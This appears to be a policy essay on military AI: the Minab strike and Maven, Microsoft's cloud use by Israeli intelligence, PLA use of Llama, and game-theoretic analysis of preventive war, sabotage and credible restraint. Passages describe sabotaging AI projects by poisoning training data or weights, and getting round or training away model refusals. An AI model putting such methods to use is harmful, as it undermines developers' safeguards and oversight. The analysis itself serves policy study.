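AI probably didn't choose the Minab school as a target, if choosing means finding the target or ordering the attack. Human analysts had classified the site years before. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack it, and Central Command's head has said that people make the final decisions. The retired general David Petraeus also thinks a person made the call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but he was giving his opinion, not describing the inquiry's findings.

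Early reports largely cleared AI. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

These accounts mostly agree that the original error was an outdated label that people had failed to correct. They disagree about whether the error went uncaught because people relied on Maven. Bloomberg's investigation deserves more weight on that point because it came later and drew on people involved in the internal inquiry, whereas several of Albergotti's sources described how the process normally works. But both rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to blame the software or defend it.

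Maven did more than supply information, because a recommended list affects which sites a busy officer looks at and how soon. A faster process also produces more mistakes from the same bad data. If one entry in 500 is wrong and nobody catches the errors, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about two wrong ones daily, even if the software adds no errors of its own.

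AI could give commanders more time for each decision, but Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, worries that driven officers may use that time to make more decisions instead. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

Albergotti's argument has some support, because after the strike Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. AI might well have saved the school if someone had asked for that function earlier. Lawfare blames the Department, not the use of AI in targeting. That seems mostly right, and it means the controller's choices about staff, data and pace matter at least as much as the model.

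### Israeli intelligence on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft sold cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry under standard terms that bar mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the ministry's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers since 2022. Their report drew on leaked documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, some of whom said officers had used the calls to research bombing targets in Gaza.

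In May 2025, after reviewing its Israeli business, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it can't see what customers do on their own servers. After the Guardian's report it ordered another review, which used Microsoft's business records and did not open the customer's files. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then switched off some subscriptions.

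The storage and the AI services are well established, because Microsoft confirmed them despite having commercial reasons not to. The link to air strikes and the best account of what the AI did still depend on unnamed sources. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that, according to an Israeli intelligence officer, the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. By this account, Microsoft's AI supplied information, and Israeli systems and officers selected the targets.

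The cut-off shows that a supplier can stop a use of a service it hosts. Anthropic could not have done this on a classified network. But the cut-off affected only some services, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. Other suppliers may be unable to stop a use. According to later reporting by the same outlets, Google and Amazon accepted terms in 2021 that forbid them from suspending Israel's access to their cloud services, even if it breaches their usage policies.

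Accounts differ on when Microsoft learned of this. The leaked documents describe a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander about moving intelligence data to the cloud. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what the unit planned to store.

### Chinese military researchers and open models

In November 2024 Reuters described a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, by adapting an early version of Llama, a model that Meta lets people download. Llama's licence barred military use. The company said the work was unauthorised, but Meta had no practical way to stop it.

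The paper is good evidence that the researchers built ChatBIT, but not that any unit used it, and no public evidence connects it to an operation or a target. Reuters could not establish how capable it was. The researchers had adapted it with only about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little for a language model.

Meta had barred all military use of Llama, but within days of the report it announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

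Chinese forces have since shown more interest in Chinese models. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, also barred military use, while the licence for its R1 model, released a month later, did not. In October 2025, after searching tenders, patents and research papers, Reuters reported that a dozen army tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. Neither establishes actual use, because a tender only shows what an army wants and an arms maker has reasons to exaggerate. Outsiders also don't know which model each buyer used, so they can't tell whether anyone broke a licence.

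### What the cases have in common, and who is missing from them

Maven's purpose widened most clearly, from labelling video to planning attacks. The change was even greater for Llama, measured against what its developer permitted. Claude fits the pattern less well, because intelligence support was agreed from the start and it was the scale and stakes that grew.

Companies that make models or rent out servers have tended to learn late how militaries used their products. This is less true of integrators. According to NDTV, former senior officers now work for Palantir to keep Maven running inside secure military networks, so Palantir probably knows much more about how the military uses Maven than Anthropic knew about its use of Claude. In every case, journalists also revealed important facts before any public inquiry did.

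But journalists don't pick cases at random. Maven is famous because it grew, and a pilot project that stayed small or failed would be unlikely to appear here. A supplier that knew about a use and quietly approved it doesn't make news either. Both patterns therefore probably look stronger in these four cases than they would in a full list of military AI systems.

Outsiders can't work out the rate of misuse because they don't know what share of it becomes public. If controllers misused 20 out of 1,000 military AI systems and half of those cases became public, outsiders would learn of ten. They would also learn of ten if controllers misused 200 of the systems, ten times as many, but kept secrets better, so that only one case in 20 became public.

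Secrecy hides good conduct as well as bad. Armed forces usually don't announce that a commander rejected a recommended target or that a lawyer told an analyst not to run a search, and the record may be classified. Most of Maven's 100,000 users are presumably doing routine work. The uses that armed forces do publicise are flattering, such as the claim that Maven helped them hit more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Even disasters get uneven attention. The public argument about AI has been almost entirely about Minab, although the UN mission also examined a second US strike on 28 February, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

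One good counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the cases still show that a supplier can't assume it will know how a military uses its model, and that a buyer's first stated purpose doesn't fix the later ones. Estimating how often things go wrong would require other evidence, such as a random sample of Maven's logs drawn by an independent auditor. The Department's report on Minab, if it publishes one, may explain how one outdated label got through, but finding out how many other outdated labels people caught in time would require the logs.

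## How do rival states reason about a controller whose intentions they cannot read?

A rival state usually knows even less about a military AI system than the company that supplied it. The rival can't read the contract, and it has good reason to doubt what the controller says in public. Its leaders have to guess how likely the controller is to use an AI advantage against them and how much they would lose if it did, and compare that with what they would lose by stopping it now.

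A rival that reasons this way may attack even if it thinks the controller will probably show restraint. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. A war between nuclear powers over AI looks improbable, mostly because it would do so much damage to both of them, but sabotage would do far less damage and is therefore easier to imagine.

### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee the result should prefer to negotiate a settlement beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting. War is then worth 40 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker one, so both would do better with any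 division that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rival states might still fight. One is that states have private information and an incentive to lie about it. If the weaker state believes its opponent would win only 30% of the time, it may offer 15, and the opponent will fight because it expects 40 from fighting. The opponent can say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak state would say the same to get a better deal.

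Military AI makes this uncertainty worse. A ministry can't prove that a powerful hacking tool works without showing the rival which flaws to repair, and it may be happy for the rival to overestimate a disappointing one.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to reassure because the party making it may later gain by breaking it. No court or police force can make a state keep its word. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise.

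For states, the same problem arises when striking first brings a large enough military advantage. In the territorial dispute, the two sides' costs of fighting add up to 40% of the stake. If a state would win 75% of the time by attacking first but only 30% by waiting for the other's attack, the 45-point difference exceeds the combined costs, and no peaceful division can keep both sides from attacking. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, even in 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals.

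### A rapid shift in power can cause war without any secrets

In Fearon's model of preventive war, each side knows the other's strength and aims, and both want to avoid the losses of fighting. But one side, here the state acquiring a new military technology, will be stronger in the next period. That state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it offers its rival generous terms. It can't bind itself to keep offering them, and it will demand more once it is stronger.

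The rival attacks if the shift is large enough compared with its cost of fighting. In Fearon's model this happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the buyer's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, C is the rival's cost of fighting, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the rival values the next period relative to this one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, because a one-time cost matters little to a patient government that expects the benefits of war to last forever.

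*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats the damage from war as permanent, which simplifies the condition for attacking. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the buyer's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a patient rival attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. Suppose war destroys 20% of the stake, so the rival attacks if the buyer's chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The rival would win 60% of the time today, so attacking is worth 60% of the remaining 80%, or 48% of the original stake. If it waits and the buyer's chance rises from 40% to 70%, the buyer will accept no less than the 56% it could get by fighting. That leaves the rival 44%, so it attacks now. If the buyer's chance rises only to 60%, the rival keeps 52% and does better by waiting.

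The speed of the shift also matters. If the same 30-point rise were spread evenly over ten periods, each shift would be only three points, and the buyer could compensate its rival at each step. AI that does the work of a million first-rate programmers might change a state's chance of winning a war by 25 points in a few years, but a chatbot portal such as GenAI.mil clearly doesn't. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. That conclusion depends on AI producing a shift that is both large and fast.

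Fearon points out that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. A controller's sincere promise never to invade therefore doesn't remove the fear, because a much stronger state can impose its terms on trade, borders or alliances without fighting.

Knowing more about an opponent can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, British officials were unsure how much more Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Theories in which states fight only because they misjudge each other can't easily explain why Britain then went to war. A rival that learned exactly what a controller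 planned to do with its AI might likewise decide to attack sooner.

### A worked example

Intentions matter more when the buyer might choose not to use its advantage. In a hypothetical example, a buyer and its rival divide something valuable, such as influence over a region, worth a total of 1 in each period.

- The rival's share is s = 0.5 today. If it attacks, its chance of winning everything is also 0.5, so on average an attack preserves its present position.
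- If the buyer gains an advantage from AI and exploits it, the rival's share falls to r = 0.1.
- The rival looks ahead over F = 4 later periods.
- Attacking now costs it c = 0.5, or half of what the whole stake is worth in one period.

An attack gives the rival an average of 0.5 in each of four periods, which makes 2, minus the cost of 0.5. That leaves 1.5. If it waits and the buyer shows restraint, it gets 2. If it waits and the buyer exploits the advantage, it gets only 0.4. Exploitation therefore costs it 1.6, and it should attack when the probability of exploitation, p, is high enough for the expected loss to exceed the cost of attacking:

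p > c / (F(s − r)) = 0.5 / 1.6 ≈ 31%

So the rival attacks even if it thinks the buyer is twice as likely to show restraint as to exploit its advantage. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | The rival attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above |
|---|---|
| No change | 31% |
| The acquisition has only a 50% chance of producing the advantage | 62.5%, if the advantage appears |
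| The buyer's advantage lasts two periods instead of four | 62.5% |
| Exploitation would leave the rival a share of 0.4 instead of 0.1 | It never attacks |
| An attack costs 0.1 | 6% |
| An attack costs 2 | It never attacks |

The rival never attacks at a cost of 2 because even certain exploitation would cost it only 1.6.

The example also shows why a purchase can provoke a rival that learns nothing from it about the buyer's aims. Suppose the rival already believes there is a 70% chance that the buyer would exploit a large advantage. Before the purchase, the rival gives the buyer a 20% chance of gaining such an advantage, so the overall probability of exploitation is 14% and the rival waits. The purchase raises the chance of an advantage to 50% and the overall probability to 35%, which is above the 31% threshold, although the rival's opinion of the buyer has not changed.

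Real leaders don't calculate like this, and the example leaves out allies, retaliation and mistakes. The example is useful mainly because it separates disagreements that people tend to confuse. Two analysts can agree about a controller's intentions and still disagree about the risk of war, because one thinks an attack would do the attacker little harm or the advantage would be large.

### Why good conduct today reassures so little

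A rival could try to estimate the probability of exploitation from the controller's past behavior. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why this behavior provides so little evidence. They study how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling".

One difficulty is what has been called the power shift problem. A state that behaves well today does so partly because other states can punish it. If AI made it much stronger than everyone else, those punishments would matter much less, so its past conduct would be a poor guide to its future conduct. A state that planned to exploit such an advantage would also have every reason to behave well until it gained it. Similarly, a financial penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times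 larger.

The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change, or may come to want different things. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival is 90% sure that the buyer's current leader would not exploit an advantage, but there is an even chance that someone else will be in office by the time the advantage arrives. If the rival thinks a successor would be 60% likely to exploit it, the overall chance of exploitation is half of 10% plus half of 60%, or 35%. With the original numbers, the rival attacks even though it trusts the current leader almost completely.

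The appendix derives the same rule slightly differently. A state refrains from preventive war only if p ≤ c/V, where V is what it would lose if its opponent exploited a decisive advantage, and p is the chance that a restrained opponent turns aggressive in the meantime. In the worked example, V is 1.6.

The Department's change of mind about Anthropic's restrictions gives rivals some reason to worry that its aims may change. The dispute was about a contract, not foreign conquest, but a foreign analyst who had treated the restrictions as a sign of the Department's intentions would have had to reassess those intentions.

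A military that buys very little AI might still arouse suspicion. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If this is typical, a rival's estimate may include models that a country's armed forces have never acquired.

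Patell and Guest still don't think the situation is hopeless. A real adversary would doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to trample the adversary. If the adversary puts each of these at 60%, given that the ones before it are true, the probability of all three is only about 22%. That is below the 31% threshold, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep it there. This leaves open whether a controller can offer reassurance that anyone would believe.

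### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can stop a rival's AI project by means much less drastic than war, and that this could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

The theory of "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, is named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks. Under this theory, if a state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals will disable the project before it finishes. Because every state knows this, none should try. The rivals would act because the state might succeed and use the AI against them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

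For the second reason, a rival might attack even a controller it mostly trusts. Suppose the rival puts the chance of deliberate exploitation at 20% and the chance that the buyer loses control at 15%, and thinks both outcomes equally bad. The combined chance is 35%, again above the threshold.

Rivals would escalate in stages, starting by spying on the developers. Next, hackers or insiders could secretly damage the training data or the model's weights so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Rivals would then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then to missile strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think those are probably unnecessary. The most serious measures would be attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

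They think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because nobody can protect a large data centre well. Burying one deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

In the worked example, the threshold falls sharply if the rival can sabotage the project at little loss to itself. Suppose a covert attack means a loss of 0.05 for the rival and has an even chance of stopping the buyer from gaining the advantage. If exploitation were otherwise certain, the attack would prevent an expected loss of 0.8, so the rival should try it whenever it thinks exploitation is more than about 6% likely. On these numbers, almost any large military AI project would be worth sabotaging.

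But if there is also a 20% chance that the buyer finds out and responds with a war that costs the rival 2, the expected cost of sabotage rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Ignoring anything the war itself might settle, the threshold rises to 56%. The case for MAIM as the default therefore depends heavily on sabotage staying limited, and it is hard to know whether it will before someone tries it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger. They want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to formally agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972.

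Karl Mueller of RAND, by contrast, lists hardening and hiding AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A well-protected data centre is a less attractive target once it is finished, but during construction a rival can see that its last chance for an easy attack is passing. Mueller's advice and the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could each be right at different stages.

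If protection did succeed, MAIM might become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that once AI projects can resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which would make deterrence highly unstable. The rival would have to skip every step on the escalation ladder at which a government can still deny involvement or back down.

Secrecy also complicates deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training a large model is unpredictable even without sabotage, which gives a saboteur cover. The same unpredictability makes it hard for the saboteur to tell whether the attack worked, and the victim may blame a rival for an ordinary engineering failure. A threat also deters only if the other side knows about it, while a covert attack works best if it goes unnoticed. States could resolve this by making their general willingness to sabotage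 known and hiding the details, much as they already do with espionage. They would still struggle to tell whether a quiet period meant that deterrence was working or that nobody had detected anything.

For military acquisition, the main weakness of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it applies to developing the most powerful models. A ministry that has already installed a general-purpose model on its own servers can put it to a new use without another training run. To prevent that, a saboteur would have to find and disable every copy, and would struggle to tell a threatening military use from a harmless one. Inspectors could perhaps verify that nobody was training a dangerous new model, but it would be harder for them to verify how officers were using an existing one.

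### Can AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Preventive war and sabotage both stem from a rival's fear that its share could fall very low, as it does in the example when exploitation leaves it with 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could overpower its rivals in most ways, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. If a state had a "strategic monopoly", even those weapons would no longer protect its rivals, because AI might, for example, track nuclear submarines, find every mobile missile launcher or make missile defence reliable.

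Fearon returned to the subject thirty years after his article, in another of the essays collected by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that artificial general intelligence would end nuclear deterrence. A state could not rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, so it could never be sure the strike would work. The opponent can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from other networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. He thinks even a huge economic and conventional lead would not make it safe to invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons.

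Suppose AI lets a state launch a disarming strike in which each enemy warhead has a 99% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. Against 200 warheads, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. Against 20 warheads, that chance is about 82%. Countries with small arsenals therefore have more reason to worry than the largest nuclear powers. But even an attacker facing 20 warheads would run a roughly one in five risk of nuclear retaliation.

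Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs. In an interview about the article, 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, they discuss three ways AI might remove a country's ability to strike back. An attacker could locate and destroy all the country's weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and its weapons, or intercept the missiles that survive. They think AI probably won't achieve this, but even a small chance of losing the ability to retaliate can frighten a government whose survival depends on it.

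Pimpale (2026) disagrees, warning in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could change the calculation. A successful first strike could begin and end a war between great powers within hours and leave the victim at the attacker's mercy. Whether this is realistic depends partly on how much the defender's own AI helps it hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts the researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, so nuclear deterrence could survive. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the same possibility, a "fog of war machine", but list it among the weapons that could destabilise the world. Both views can be true, because AI that protects a state's ability to retaliate by hiding its missiles can also make other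 states less safe by hiding an approaching attack.

At present, the sceptics seem to have the better case about the largest nuclear powers, because they only have to show that a few weapons would survive, while their opponents have to show that almost none would. In the worked example, the rival's share after exploitation would then stay well above 0.1, since a state that can destroy its opponent's cities need not accept every demand. If that share never falls below 0.4, the rival never attacks. Fearon noted in 1995 that a declining state wouldn't need to attack early if it could commit to resisting larger demands later. Secure nuclear weapons probably make such resistance more believable, at least when the demands threaten a country's survival.

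This gives little comfort to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Another state's AI advantage could leave them much worse off, but they usually can't stop a great power by attacking it. For them, having to live with whatever the controller decides is a greater danger than starting a preventive war.

Even correct arguments about nuclear deterrence don't remove the danger if leaders don't believe them. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent next year has the same reason to act as one that is right. According to a commentary from LawAI, a research group on law and AI, the winner of the race to artificial general intelligence won't rule the world if the technology leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and if it threatens deterrence, other countries will take great risks to preserve their ability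 to strike back, whoever wins. Either way, governments have less to gain from a decisive lead than its advocates suggest.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Researchers who agree on the theory can still reach very different estimates of the probability of preventive conflict over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme. Burdette's group, RAND researchers who include Mueller, titled their 2025 article *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*.

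History gives some support to both. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. After 1945, even Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it, although China was then far weaker and had at most a handful of weapons. An attack on a major nuclear power today would risk far greater retaliation than the United States faced from China then.

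This is why the expected loss from attacking probably matters more than any other number in the example. If a preventive strike had even a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, and the rival's loss in such a war were 40 times the value of the stake in one period, the expected loss from the strike would be at least 2 and the rival would never attack. Patell and Guest reply that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war if it believed the alternative was the end of its country. In the example, that belief would make the loss from exploitation far greater than 1.6, because the leaders would be considering more than four periods and more than a share of influence. Before taking that risk, a rival's leaders would have to be very sure of the threat and expect the attack to stop the buyer. A strike on data centres might only delay a project and remove any doubt the buyer had about using its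 advantage.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of retaliation, at least at first. Mueller warns that a state can't easily retaliate for sabotage, hacking or assassination if it can't prove who was responsible, so the threat of punishment deters these attacks less well than it deters missiles. This supports MAIM's prediction that states will often try to interfere with rivals' AI, but not its prediction that these attempts will produce a stable peace, since a state may sabotage the other side's project while speeding up its own.

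Analysts also disagree over whether uncertainty itself makes an attack more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that it does in her essay for the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before artificial general intelligence, when states don't know how close their rivals are and may misjudge them, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage answers that the speed of the race already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may decide it has to strike first.

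The worked example supports Kreps only in part. The rival was more willing to wait when it gave the acquisition a 50% chance of producing an advantage than when it was certain of one. If an open race proved that the advantage was real and close, the rival would lose that reason to wait. Openness helps when rivals overestimate what a controller has bought, and they may well do so for much military AI, since armed forces and their suppliers both like to advertise success. A defence ministry would reassure its rivals more by publishing disappointing test results than by publishing its successes, though few ministers would want to do so.

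## Can a controller make believable promises about future use?

A controller can make a promise believable if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking the promise, or if it gives up the ability to break it. Both are hard to arrange for military AI, because outsiders can rarely see how an army uses a model and because better AI may keep raising the gains from cheating. Governments have made several pledges about military AI since 2023, but they would lose little by breaking them.

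Imperfect promises can still help. In the worked example, the rival attacks only if it thinks the chance that the buyer will exploit its advantage is above about 31%. Suppose its initial estimate is 35%. One measure that cuts this estimate by a tenth lowers it to 31.5%, still just above the threshold, and a second such measure lowers it to about 28%. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weak measures. Much of their reasoning about threats to a country's survival also applies to smaller promises, such as a promise not to use a model to attack a neighbour's power grid.

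### Four ways to put a cost on a promise

Any government can say that it means no harm, so a rival learns little from the statement alone. A costly signal is an action that reveals or changes a state's intentions because it carries a cost. Patell and Guest examine four kinds, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek. In all four, the state that makes the promise bears the cost, but the kinds differ in when it does so and in how its later conduct affects the amount.

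| Signal | When the state pays | If it keeps the promise | If it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | It pays the penalty |
| Sunk costs | Now | It pays in full | It pays in full |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | It pays in full | It pays in full |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | It recovers nothing |

A state ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty if it later breaks a promise. The usual way is to make the promise in public, so that voters and other governments will think less of leaders who break it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could do little to punish a dominant state, so an aggressive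 state can make the promise and break it once it has the advantage.

Sunk costs don't make a promise believable, though they look more serious because the state pays them at once. A ministry could spend heavily on research into making models follow their written rules, but it can't get the money back by keeping its promise, so the spending gives it no reason to do so. The spending could still be a useful signal if peaceful states were willing to pay more than aggressive ones, but aggressive states have more reason to pay. Suppose a buyer would lose 0.5 in a preventive attack, on the scale of the worked example. A buyer with no aggressive plans would pay up to 0.5 to avoid the attack. A buyer that expects to gain 1.6 by exploiting its advantage would pay up to 2.1, because it would lose that gain as well. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive buyer would therefore also deter the peaceful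 one.

Instalment costs have the same weakness. Quek's example is a nuclear base in a foreign country, which shows that a state is willing to defend that country. The state pays a sunk cost to build the base and instalment costs to maintain it. Such payments would do little to reassure a rival, since a state with aggressive plans could keep paying until it was ready to act, and it would pay the same amount whether or not it kept its promise.

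With reducible costs, the state pays first and recovers the money if it behaves as promised. In Quek's example, a government signals its willingness to fight by building bomb shelters, which are expensive now but reduce its losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to signal restraint. The state hands over a deposit and loses it if it breaks the promise. An aggressive state can pay the deposit too, but if the deposit is large enough, it will then do better by keeping the promise.

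### How large must the penalty be?

For a promise to be believable, the penalty for breaking it has to exceed the gain. In the worked example, the rival loses 1.6 if the buyer exploits its advantage. If the buyer gains the same amount, the penalty has to be greater than 1.6.

| Penalty for breaking the promise | Buyer's result if the gain is 1.6 | Buyer's result if AI raises the gain to 16 |
|---|---|---|
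| A damaged reputation, worth 0.3 | Gains 1.3 | Gains 15.7 |
| A forfeited deposit of 2 | Loses 0.4 | Gains 14 |

The deposit works at first but is not enough once the gain rises tenfold, and the damage to reputation is never enough. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could keep up with the gain if it grew with the buyer's economy or consisted of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

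The buyer must also expect to lose its deposit if it cheats. If it would gain 1.6 by cheating, a deposit of 2 deters it only if it thinks the chance of losing the deposit is at least 80%. A chance that high is plausible for a disarming attack, which everyone would notice, but much less plausible for secret surveillance or for giving a new task to a model on a classified network. Outsiders took about three years to learn what Israeli intelligence was storing on Microsoft's servers.

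A deposit of this kind can protect the rival without revealing what the buyer wants. If the rival will attack any buyer that refuses to pay, both peaceful and aggressive buyers will pay and then keep the promise. But a later leader who valued domination at 3 instead of 1.6 would break the promise and forfeit the deposit.

Someone also has to hold the deposit, and if the holder returns it on a fixed date, the state can wait until then to cheat. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to keep many of the state's AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction over which it has little control. The state could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. A state strong enough to dominate a rival might take the chips back by force, but it would have to act against the host and the rival at the same time.

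The penalty could also be automatic. For example, sensors could cut the power to a country's main military data centres if they detected that it had launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in a similar way, since a complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm that shut down the data centres would be very dangerous, because an enemy could forge evidence of a strike to disable the country's defences.

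Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they are not sure that it should. The Trump administration won't let even an American supplier disable a system it depends on, so it would be very unlikely to give a foreign host that power.

### Giving up the ability to break the promise

A foreclosure guarantee makes a feared later action very difficult or impossible, whatever the controller then wants. It would hold even if the gain from that action grew, because the state could no longer obtain the gain. For example, a government could acquire only models that either lack a dangerous ability or refuse to use it even when their operator orders them to. Patell and Guest describe several obstacles, and none looks close to being solved.

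Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Users often get around trained refusals, sometimes just by rewording the question. A military buyer may also not want reliable refusals, as the Department's dispute with Anthropic showed, but a model that could never refuse its operator could not provide this kind of guarantee.

Proving the guarantee to a rival would be even harder. The rival would need to know that every powerful model it has heard of is safe, and that there are no others. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals with little compute, so a model that passes an inspection could lose them a week later. To rule out hidden models, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country and search for secret data centres. They would also learn things that their own government could use to build better models, so the inspected country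 would have good reason to keep them out.

Research also makes such promises difficult because harmless discoveries can have military uses. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help marine biologists build better underwater sensors, which a navy could then use to find submarines. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

A safe model could also help build a successor that has no guarantee, unless it refused to work on any successor without one. Patell and Guest think such a refusal would be extremely difficult to achieve and could be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct mistakes in a model's aims, and a method for making a model's principles permanent would work just as well for bad principles.

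Weapons may be easier to restrict than general-purpose models. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after someone attacks their owner. Software would have to determine whether an attack had taken place, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false data. The owner might want to unlock the weapons for a first strike, and the enemy might want to keep them locked during its own attack. A limit on location is simpler, because a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to determine its position. But neither kind of limit would reassure a rival much unless it covered a large part of the arsenal.

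### Writing sovereignty into the model's instructions

A model specification is a document that describes how developers want a model to behave, and they train the model to follow it. Patell and Guest propose adding to these specifications a principle of respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. They think the principle would send a signal even if officials could get around it fairly easily, and a stronger one if institutional rules made it hard to remove.

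Companies could adopt the proposal at little expense and without new technology. But an army would find it difficult to apply, since much military planning concerns other countries' territory. The model would have to determine whether an operation was defence or aggression, and it might have only the information its operator had given it. In the United States, the proposal also conflicts with Hegseth's January order on usage policy constraints. A rival would probably give the principle little weight while the buyer was demanding the right to ignore such principles.

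### What a chip could prove

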